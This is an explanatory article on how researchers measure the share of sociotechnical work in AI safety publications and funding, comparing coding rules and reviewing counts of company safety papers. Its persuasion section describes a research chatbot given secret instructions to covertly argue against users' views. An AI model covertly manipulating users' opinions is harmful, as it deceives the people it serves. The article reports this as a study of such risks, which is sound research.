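# Measuring the share of sociotechnical work in AI safety publications and funding

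## The dispute over AI safety's technical focus, and what a share measures

AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits. Much of their work is engineering, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, attacking models to find weak points, and tracing the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Critics argue that this treats a partly social problem as a technical one, because the harm a system does also depends on who uses it, who supervises it and what the surrounding institution rewards. If the field neglects people and institutions, only a small share of its publications and funding should deal with them, and several groups of researchers have gone through papers, tests and grants to measure that share.

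### Safety research and ethics research

Many of the critics come from, or side with, the neighbouring field of AI ethics. The boundary between the two fields depends on who draws it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment (a system acting against its makers' intentions), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It defines AI ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

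*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 AI ethics papers. The safety papers dealt mainly with models' technical capabilities, their robustness and attacks on them. The ethics papers dealt with biased decisions, unfair outcomes, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against automated decisions. Only the ethics papers discussed participatory methods, in which researchers work with the people a system affects. Opaque models, bad benchmarks and weak governance were concerns in both fields. Some of the contrast comes from how the papers were selected, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and the safety papers from an earlier dataset plus 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

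The fields also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to philosophers who feared that a superintelligent machine could end humanity, and ethics research to social science and applied ethics. They also name two complaints that keep the fields divided. The "distraction argument" against safety research is that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. The "scoping argument" against ethics research is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on.

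Much ethics research is also technical. Silva found that 69% of ethics papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 94% of safety papers. Only about 10% of ethics papers studied people directly, compared with 1% of safety papers. The number of ethics papers is therefore a poor measure of how much work addresses people and institutions.

### What "sociotechnical" means

The usual word for that work is "sociotechnical". *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) traces the concept to a 1951 study of labour in coal mines. A sociotechnical system combines technical and social parts, both of which have to work for the technology to do its job. Sociotechnical work on AI therefore studies or changes an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it, though researchers disagree about exactly which work qualifies.

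The experience of Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows why an AI system's surroundings matter. Penda built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. Penda's quality team audited 100 responses from the first version and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. Yet Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool so that serious warnings popped up in red. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left the problem uncorrected almost as often as colleagues who were not shown them.

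Some of the causes had nothing to do with the model. Certain clinicians typed up their notes late, so a patient could already be collecting the medicine when the warning about it appeared. Penda coached staff to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their response to warnings compared with that of their peers. Unresolved warnings then became much rarer. Over the study, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. (OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

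Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported less encouraging results from a later randomised trial of the tool, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, and after adjustment the difference was not statistically significant. That result can't be attributed to the clinicians, because treatment failed so rarely in both groups that any tool had little room to improve outcomes. But testing GPT-4o alone could not have shown how rarely clinicians would follow its advice in full.

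Patients run into the same gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and let most of them consult one of three chatbots. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the missing details from users. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failure. In either medical case, a count would class benchmarking the model as technical work, and watching clinicians at their desks or changing when they write their notes as sociotechnical work.

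### The solutionism charge

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of the criticism, but it predates the current dispute over AI safety and criticizes fair machine learning, a branch of ethics research that tries to build unbiased algorithms. It describes five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they leave social context out of their models.

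Their running example is a program that scores defendants to help a judge decide whether to release them before trial. Its makers may guarantee that, at certain score thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. The guarantee assumes that the judge follows the scores. Judges do so inconsistently, and a judge who overrides the program more often for some defendants than for others can void the guarantee.

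A diligent engineer could respond by modelling the judge as well, but could still fall into the solutionism trap, which is the failure to see that the best solution may involve no technology. Designers who start from a program and keep adding context to it never ask whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues name two situations in which more modelling will not help. In one, people still dispute what fairness requires, and code would lock in one side's answer. In the other, the social setting is too complex to model, so an approximation is as likely to do harm as good.

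Other researchers soon applied the argument to AI safety. The general charge of solutionism is that the AI safety community looks for technical fixes to problems that are partly social or political. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) argued that the field's wider sociotechnical inquiry went no further than evaluating catastrophes that threaten human survival. As an example of solutionism, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that safety researchers avoid the awkward question of which human values are at stake by having a machine infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

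Critics differ in how strongly they object to the technical focus. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that concentrates on technical remedies. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of the whole system of software, operators, managers and rules, so a perfectly reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts a role for technical alignment but warns against treating it as a complete solution, since well-behaved systems can still produce bad results once they interact with one another and with institutions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that technical experts have claimed authority over questions that call for sociotechnical expertise. *Toward a Theory of Value in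 AI Alignment* (2026) is the most hostile, arguing that the technical focus helps developers evade accountability.

Ethics research is also open to this criticism. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines technological solutionism as the expectation that technology can solve all social problems, and identifies a similar "ethical solutionism" in which organisations offer principles as the solution.

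No percentage could settle whether developers are evading accountability. But all these versions of the criticism are stronger if sociotechnical work is scarce, and researchers can measure scarcity. Critics want the number for that reason, and Silva and Oduro produced one themselves. The number is just as useful to defenders of the field, because the criticism is out of date if a large part of safety research already deals with institutions. Defenders may also accept a low number and argue that it reflects a sensible division of labour.

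Funders and strategists have a more practical interest, since they want to know where research is concentrated and where it is missing before they place money. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers from three leading companies by approach to find this out for corporate research. One philanthropic funder alone, Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of the field's donors.

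### What a share is made of

A share is a fraction whose denominator is the pool, the set of papers, evaluations or grants being counted. The counter uses a written inclusion rule to decide what enters the pool. The numerator is the part of the pool that the counter classifies as sociotechnical, using a written coding rule.

The counter must also choose a unit and a weight. The unit is the thing counted, such as a paper, an evaluation (a test of an AI system), a grant, a dollar or a person. The weight is how much each unit adds to the total. A counter can weight all papers equally, or weight them by citations so that influential work counts for more. Weighting grants by their size amounts to counting dollars. Comparisons between institutions often use fractional authorship, which divides credit for a paper according to each institution's share of the authors. A company that employs one of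 a paper's four authors gets credit for a quarter of the paper.

In symbols, give each item i in the pool a weight w_i, and let s_i be 1 if the item is sociotechnical and 0 if it isn't. Then

share = (sum of w_i × s_i) / (sum of w_i)

The choice of w can matter more than anything else in the formula. Here is an invented portfolio of ten projects, each with one grant and one paper.

| Project | Sociotechnical? | Grant ($ thousand) | Citations |
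|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing computations inside a model | No | 1,000 | 120 |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | No | 800 | 110 |
| Automated attacks on a chatbot | No | 600 | 70 |
| Using one model to check another | No | 400 | 40 |
| Testing a model's knowledge of chemistry | No | 400 | 30 |
| Detecting deception in laboratory tasks | No | 300 | 20 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | No | 100 | 10 |
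| Field trial of an alert tool with clinic staff | Yes | 250 | 360 |
| Incident reporting between hospitals | Yes | 90 | 25 |
| Interviews with nurses who use a chatbot | Yes | 60 | 15 |
| **Total** | **3 of 10** | **4,000** | **800** |

With equal weights, 3 of 10 projects are sociotechnical, or 30%. Weighted by funding, the share is 400 out of 4,000, or 10%. Weighted by citations, it is 400 out of 800, or 50%. The projects are classified the same way in all three calculations, and a critic could quote the 10% and a defender the 50% without either miscalculating.

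The funding share is low because the average sociotechnical project here cost $133,000, while the average for the others was $514,000. Interviews are cheaper than large computing jobs, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that a funder rejected sociotechnical proposals. The citation share depends heavily on one popular paper, the field trial. Without it, the citation share drops from 50% to 9%, while the share of projects drops only from 30% to 22%.

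In real data too, cross-field work can look rare or common depending on whether one counts papers or people. Roytburg and Miller labelled 6,442 conference papers by their keywords and called a paper "mixed" if it used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. Mixed papers made up 9.5% of the total. Mixed authors, whose papers taken together used both vocabularies, made up 18.3% of all authors and 51% of authors with at least two papers. The author shares are higher partly because someone who has written one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as a mixed author without having written a mixed paper.

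Shares of grants and shares of dollars can differ just as easily. In 2025, three of the donors in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* were Coefficient Giving, which made 226 grants worth $400 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 worth $35 million, and Schmidt Sciences, which made 27 worth $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 26% of the three donors' grants but supplied 8% of their dollars. If its priorities differ from Coefficient Giving's, they will have about three times as much weight in a count of grants as in a count of dollars.

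### The steps of a count

Measuring the share of sociotechnical work in AI safety involves defining the term, collecting publications or funding records, coding them, checking the coding and interpreting the result. Silva and Oduro's study is a useful example because they explain their choices at each step.

Defining means writing the inclusion and coding rules before seeing the results. The pair call their definitions their main design decision. They chose the narrow meaning of safety that leading AI companies use in their risk policies, and put general work on reliability in another class. They also classed most research on social bias in language models as ethics, which they concede makes some of their findings true by construction. To compensate, they added measures that do not depend on the label, such as the words used in an abstract for the harm being studied.

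The pool consists of all 69,344 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, minus 54 that had no usable abstract. This rule is clear, but it excludes preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that much of the latest safety research appears there.

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to exactly one class. This single-label coding counts a paper with two subjects under only one of them. A first pass kept 8,374 candidates. A second, more detailed pass confirmed 6,408 of them, 2,182 as safety and the rest as ethics.

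To check the labels, the researchers ran a different model over samples of the same papers. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass. They matched 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in, but most papers passed that test, so some agreement was expected by chance. A statistic that corrects for this was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. One author then judged the disagreements and upheld the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. This procedure would have missed mistakes that both models made.

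Interpreting a share requires knowing the choices that produced it. The finding that about 1% of safety papers study people is based on abstracts from ten conferences, with every paper weighted equally and safety defined narrowly. This method would have missed a paper that mentions its user study only in the body text, as well as a company's unpublished trial with its own customers. Whether a share that low would prove the solutionism charge is a separate question that needs other kinds of evidence.

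## Deciding which work counts as sociotechnical

To count sociotechnical work, a coder needs a rule that can classify every paper. The literature supports at least five. A coder can classify a paper by its topic, by how much of the AI system's surroundings it examines, by whether the system is already in use, by whether the paper deals with the model or its context, or by whether it studies the technical and social parts together. Different rules often give different classifications for the same paper.

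### Coding by topic

The simplest rule counts a paper as sociotechnical if its main subject is a recognised social issue such as fairness, accountability or labour. The subject is usually clear from the title and abstract, so the rule is practical for tens of thousands of papers. It also matches the critics' concerns.

A coder can't tell from a paper's topic what the researchers did. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, built a test of social bias in models that read images. A typical item shows a generated picture of a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The right answer is always "unknown". Across 23 models, the share of neutral answers averaged 29 percentage points lower with pictures than with the original text versions. Human annotators checked the quality of the pictures, but the study included no users, employers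 or officials. A rule based on topic would still count it as sociotechnical.

The same goes for three common methods that Dean and colleagues list for making a model fair: adjusting the data before training, the model during training, and the outputs afterwards. An engineer can use all three without studying anyone who uses the model.

The rule also misses work on institutions that appears under a technical heading such as alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for engineers, opens its alignment section with examples of companies that lied to customers about cigarettes or cut corners on safety. It warns that companies with similar incentives may choose the goals of powerful AI systems. Großmann's critique of alignment likewise deals with what happens when well-behaved systems interact with institutions.

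### Coding by level of context

A rule based on what researchers examine avoids some of these mistakes. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper, sort safety evaluations into three layers according to their target:

- The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, tested in isolation. An evaluation here might measure how often a model makes factual errors, or inspect its training data.
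- The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its output. Researchers might ask whether it works equally well for different groups, or whether users come to rely on it too much.
- The systemic impact layer covers the larger systems that the AI becomes part of, such as an economy, a society or the natural environment. The larger system can also be fairly small, as when researchers study how a tool changes the care that a clinic provides.

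Researchers can study misinformation at the levels of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. A capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. A study of systemic impact examines whether public trust in the media suffers, which depends on such things as fact-checking institutions.

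To calculate a share from the layers, a coder can count the human interaction and systemic impact layers as sociotechnical and the capability layer as technical. This split is the coder's own, since Weidinger and colleagues call the whole framework sociotechnical and regard capability tests as a necessary part of it.

The main advantage is that a coder can usually classify a paper from its methods section. A coder can also report the two upper layers separately, which distinguishes studies of individual users from studies of institutions. Some evaluations belong in more than one layer, and Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries as gradual. For example, a person who attacks a chatbot to see what it will reveal is testing a capability, but if researchers record how difficult the attacker found it, they are also measuring human interaction.

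The human interaction layer is also very broad. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speeds and message lengths, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The experiments needed human participants to produce a result, so they belong in the human interaction layer. But the participants were recruited to discuss an assigned question on a platform built for research, and the layer rule puts this work in the same class as studies of clinicians who use a tool while a patient waits.

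Finally, Weidinger and colleagues designed the layers for evaluations, so a coder has to stretch the definitions to fit other work, such as a training method or a proposed law.

### Coding by stage

Another option is to count research on deployed systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, defend this dividing line by arguing that a model can behave differently in a product than in a laboratory. Products add search tools, filters and instructions to the model. Other developers who build on the same model may leave out safeguards that the original maker includes in its own app.

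The rule covers an important area, because most of the harm to users happens in deployed systems. But research on a deployed system doesn't always study people. For example, the rule counts an engineer's search of a live product's logs for software faults, which is purely technical. It also leaves out sociotechnical work done before release, such as nurses helping to design a tool.

Many subjects don't clearly belong to one stage. Strauss and colleagues describe model bias as a deployment-stage issue, but their definition of the category refers to biases embedded in data, training and alignment. They also created a category for post-deployment risks that includes persuasiveness and excessive agreement with users, but several papers on those behaviours were labelled as alignment because each paper could have only one label. When they used two language models to recheck the papers on testing,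 the models classified only about 15–35% as dealing substantively with post-deployment issues and left many unclassified.

More stages would help a little. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) divides a system's life into design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning, so a coder could separate a product's launch from its daily use. Experiments that imitate daily use would still be hard to classify.

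The best example of those is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. They used it for a four-week settling-in period and then for eight weeks of treatment. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After five weeks only a third of that group had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw the subject mentioned. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

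The participants used an assistant in their ordinary lives, mostly on subjects they chose. But the researchers built the platform for the study and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. A coder could defend classifying the system as deployed or as not deployed.

### Coding by object

Some funders care more about what a study tries to make safer than about when it happens. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines systemic safety as work on the wider risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Under an object rule like this, a paper counts as sociotechnical if it deals with the context in which AI operates rather than the model.

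The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* gave grant applicants a pair of contrasting examples, again about misinformation. Training a model further to make its statements more accurate was out of scope, while helping people trust legitimate digital content, even if AI output remains unreliable, was in scope. This distinction is easy to apply and identifies systems-level work better than the topic, layer or stage rules do.

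However, the context of an AI system includes a lot of technology. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines systemic safety research as applying machine learning to hazards in the surroundings of AI systems. Its examples include programs that detect network intruders or repair insecure code, and forecasting tools for political leaders. An intrusion detector protects the context, but its designers may never study an organisation to build one. The institute's list also mixes institutional projects, such as incident reporting and insurance markets, with technical ones, such as identifiers for AI agents. So anyone measuring the share of sociotechnical work can't simply count everything that a funder labels "systemic".

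The results of the object rule also depend on which papers are in the pool. Delaney and Guest excluded systemic safety and fixes to systems already in use from their survey of company research, so their sample would contain little systemic safety work under any coding rule.

### Dobbe's argument and the interaction rule

The topic, layer, stage and object rules all classify a paper as either sociotechnical or not. Dobbe argues that the interactions between technical and social factors matter most for safety.

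The argument starts from the system-safety view that safety is a property of the whole system, because harm arises from how the parts interact in a particular environment. Those parts include the model, its interface, the work instructions and the people affected. Reliability, by contrast, can be a property of a single part, so engineers can establish that a model consistently produces the right output by testing the model alone.

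Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe gives two reasons why reliability can't substitute for safety. First, reliable parts can make up a dangerous system. A facial recognition program used to marginalise a group does more harm the more accurate it is. Second, a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast is usually tolerable.

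So nobody can call a model safe without considering where it will be used. Engineers should first identify what the whole system has to prevent, then derive requirements for the model, the staff and the connections between them. Today's developers mostly work in the opposite order, taking a finished model and adding filters and further training. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings would be better off with simpler models or other solutions.

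This is also why Dobbe objects to splitting the work. The International AI Safety Report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out the user, and therefore remedies such as training requirements, protocols and bans. Separate working groups drafted the technical and non-technical measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each group may do good work without anyone examining how the two kinds of measure affect each other.

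*Unsafe at any AUC* gives an example from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner was acceptable because it had performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Testing only the subsystem or studying only the pilots could easily have missed the problem.

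Dobbe's argument is a convincing reason not to treat a benchmark score as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to neglect research on components. Airlines can plan for bad forecasts only if someone has measured how often forecasts are wrong. An improvement to a widely used model also reaches thousands of workplaces that no safety engineer will ever analyse individually.

Perhaps no count would satisfy Dobbe, but a count can at least use an interaction rule, which includes a paper only if it examines how the technical and social parts of a particular system affect each other. For example, two fields might each publish ten papers, five of them on training models. In the first field, the other five are interviews with office workers that never examine the software. In the second, they are field trials that test a tool together with the routines of the staff who use it. Under a rule that requires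 only social content, both fields score 50%. Under the interaction rule, the first field scores 0% and the second 50%, which reflects the difference Dobbe cares about.

But papers are the wrong unit for Dobbe's purpose. A hospital's engineers could publish tests of a model, its sociologists could publish a study of a ward, and a safety team could combine the two in an internal report. Someone would then have analysed the whole system, but neither paper would meet the interaction rule. Following Dobbe's argument would mean listing deployed systems and checking whether anyone had analysed each one as a whole. Outsiders would struggle to compile that list because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, companies keep most of their data on live systems to themselves. The interaction rule is therefore the closest a count of papers can get to this. It measures where researchers direct their attention,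 and a high share would not make any particular system safe.

### Six papers under five rules

The differences are easier to see in real papers. *Melange* is the bias benchmark, and the two persuasion studies show the contrast between a short experiment and weeks of ordinary use. Korom and colleagues' study of the alert tool in Penda Health's clinics is the example of a deployed system.

In a governance proposal, Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies share some of their data on high-risk products with outsiders. Firms would provide event logs, records of how the system operated, and details such as model versions and known limitations. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed.

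*SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that draws 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. One model then generates prompts meant to make another break a rule, and the method pairs each bad answer with a compliant one. Training on these pairs raised average rule-compliance scores for three open models, for example from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The specification is a company's policy document, but the researchers take it as given and don't study how the company wrote it or how it affects users.

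| Paper | Topic | Level | Stage | Object | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, training method | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rezaei and colleagues, bias benchmark | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion trial | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Velez and colleagues, chatbot in ordinary use | No | Yes | Yes (borderline) | No | Yes |
| Strauss and colleagues, governance proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
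| Korom and colleagues, tool in clinics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Share** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **4 of 6 (67%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **2 of 6 (33%)** |

Six papers picked for their variety can't be used to estimate the share in the whole field, but they show how much the share depends on the rule. It doubles from 33% to 67% when a coder switches from the topic rule to the level-of-context rule. Worse, three of the rules give 33% but count different papers. The topic and interaction rules have no papers in common, so two studies could report the same percentage while describing entirely separate sets of papers. Five of the six papers count under at least one rule, and none counts under all five.

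Several cells are debatable. Velez and colleagues pass the interaction rule because their main finding depended on both the chatbot's instructions and its users' habits. The chatbot could persuade people but had little effect because they rarely gave it an opportunity. Velez and colleagues fail the object rule because they altered the chatbot and measured its users' opinions, but did not study or protect any wider institution. Strauss and colleagues fail the interaction rule because they propose arrangements for a whole industry without examining a particular system. A more lenient coder could pass them, since their proposal links technical records to legal rights.

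The stage column is the least stable, with a share that ranges from 33% to 67% depending on how a coder applies the stage rule. The share falls to 2 of 6 if the coder leaves out the borderline case. It rises to 4 of 6 if the coder keeps that case and follows Strauss and colleagues in treating bias as a deployment issue, which adds *Melange*.

### A codebook

No single rule is sufficient, but a coder can combine several. The coder uses the first three steps to decide whether an item is sociotechnical, meaning it deals with both an AI system and the people or institutions around it, then uses the remaining steps to record what kind of sociotechnical work it is.

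1. Write one sentence on what the researchers observed, changed or proposed. Leave out their motives. The introduction to *Melange* warns of social harm in real-world use, and the one to *SpecAlign* discusses companies' changing policies, but neither study examines those things.
2. Check whether people, organisations or institutions appear in that sentence. Annotators who only label data or check outputs don't count, unless the study is about the annotators' own experience. If nobody appears, code the item as technical and stop.
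3. Check whether an AI system, or a type of AI system, appears as well. If it doesn't, code the item as social research and stop. Everything that remains is sociotechnical.
4. Tag the layer as human interaction, systemic impact or both.
5. Tag the setting as a laboratory, a trial in ordinary use or a live product. For a proposal that nobody has tried, write "proposal".
6. Add the tag "systems-level" if the object is the whole system of use, such as an oversight arrangement or an institution.
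7. Add the tag "integrated" if the item examines how technical and social parts affect each other in a particular setting.
8. Record the topic separately, and never use it to decide steps 2 or 3.

For the six papers, this procedure gives a sociotechnical share of 4 in 6, a systems-level share of 2 in 6, and an integrated share of 2 in 6. Reporting all three shares is more informative than reporting only one.

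Step 4 allows more than one label per paper, unlike the single-label coding used by Delaney and Guest and by Strauss and colleagues. This choice can change the systemic share. Korom and colleagues studied both how clinicians responded to alerts and how a clinic's routines affected care. With one label, that paper counts as human interaction, leaving only the governance proposal in the systemic layer, or 17% of the six papers. With multiple labels, the systemic share is 33%, but the layers add up to 117%, counting the two technical papers as capability work. A coder who needs a total of 100%, for instance to divide a budget, can count half of the paper in each layer, which makes the systemic share 25%. Otherwise it is clearer to report each label as a percentage of all papers and mention that labels overlap.

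Coders need a rule for borderline cases, or they will settle them by instinct. A good first test is whether the study could still produce its main result without its human participants or organisations. If it could, the item is technical. *Melange*, for example, could report its scores without the people who checked its pictures. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions, so they would have nothing to report without their participants.

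If the answer is still unclear, the coder should mark the item as borderline, write down the reason, and calculate the share twice, once without any borderline items and once with all of them. For example, a coder could reasonably object that recruits in an experiment are not "around" an AI system, and mark the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues as borderline. The sociotechnical share would then be 50% without the trial and 67% with it, which shows how much the result depends on that decision.

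Coders should test the rules on a sample before they start. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, first sorted protective measures into the 23 subcategories of an existing taxonomy and found that some did not fit. A trial run reveals such gaps and lets two coders compare their answers while the rules are still easy to change.

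## Counting the safety papers of AI companies

AI companies build the most capable models and hold most of the data on how people use them, so their research is an obvious place to test the solutionism charge. Two studies have counted this research in detail. Delaney and Guest surveyed three companies, and Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six universities. Neither study used a coding rule for sociotechnical work. A sociotechnical share can't be calculated from Delaney and Guest's counts, but a roughly similar figure can be calculated from those of Strauss and colleagues, although their headline figure makes the calculation easy to get wrong.

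### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Zoe Williams read existing research agendas, consulted experts and settled on 11 categories of "safe AI development". They use the term to mean building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse.

The researchers included papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published on their websites, and papers whose first author listed one of these companies as an affiliation. Each paper had to date from January 2022 to July 2024 and be relevant to safe AI development, which the researchers usually judged from the title and abstract. They found papers by going through the companies' websites by hand and running a program that searched a large preprint server for safety-related words in titles. They gave each paper a single label and used a language model to check their choices.

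The first version of the study reported 61 papers. An error in the code had left out another 19, and the corrected version has 80.

| Category | Aim of the research | First version | Corrected | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people find it hard to judge | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people understand | 17 | 19 | 24% |
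| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire power | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match the information inside it | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find safer alternatives to today's way of building AI | 2 | 2 | 3% |
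| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build simple misaligned models to experiment on | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | | **61** | **80** | **100%** (before rounding) |

Ten of the 19 recovered papers were about human feedback, so that category rose from 34% to 39% while interpretability fell from 28% to 24%. The four largest categories kept their order. The error mattered more in the smallest categories, where missing a few papers can make it look as if there is a research gap. The first version had named unlearning as an approach on which the companies had published nothing, but the corrected count was two papers.

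These percentages don't measure the share of sociotechnical work, because the researchers left most such work out of the pool. They excluded systemic safety, fixes to systems already in use, and technical governance. Technical governance means technical tools that support the governance of AI, such as measures that make a risky model harder to steal. Even if the three companies had published 500 papers on hospitals and regulators, the table would be the same, so it is not evidence that the companies ignore institutions.

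A few of the 80 papers could still be sociotechnical. The human feedback category covers "debate", a technique in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. An experiment on whether human judges reach better decisions this way would count under the codebook above, since it would have no result without the judges. A paper that only uses people's ratings as training data would not count. The category's total combines both kinds of work.

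### Missed papers and disputed labels

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, checked the part of the data he knew best and reported the results in a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong post that shared the study. He estimated that the dataset omitted about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output from the period. He also found two papers mislabelled as interpretability.

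The complaint about labels was mostly a misunderstanding. Conmy had looked at a file of labels assigned by a language model, and Oscar Delaney replied that the researchers had since reviewed those labels. The final version put one of the two papers under safety by design and the other under human feedback.

Conmy listed seven publications missing from the dataset: three that clearly qualified as interpretability, two blog posts that he considered as good as some Anthropic posts in the dataset, and two papers that would qualify under a broad definition, which he thought fair because the study had defined human feedback so broadly. Delaney explained that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link from the company's website. The researchers did not add them, because correcting one company's list after a complaint would have made the comparison between companies less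 consistent.

That was a reasonable decision, but the omissions affect the result. Adding the three clear cases would raise interpretability's share from 19 of 80 papers to 22 of 83 (27%), and adding all seven items would raise it to 26 of 87 (30%). The seven items came from one researcher's knowledge of one category at one company.

The blog posts are a separate problem because companies use the word "paper" differently. The dataset includes Anthropic's short updates on interpretability because Anthropic's website lists them as papers. Google DeepMind published comparable posts on a forum, which the search did not cover. Delaney said the researchers preferred to accept each company's usage. This gives more credit to companies that use the word more loosely.

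The zero for multi-agent safety may also understate the work done. Delaney and Guest themselves note that DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had published a suite of tests for cooperation between AI systems. Its papers in this area failed the inclusion rule for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title, like "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained no search term.

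### A wider pool

Strauss and colleagues used a broader scope, including both policy and engineering research from the whole life of a product. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared all five with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The papers they studied date from January 2020 to March 2025.

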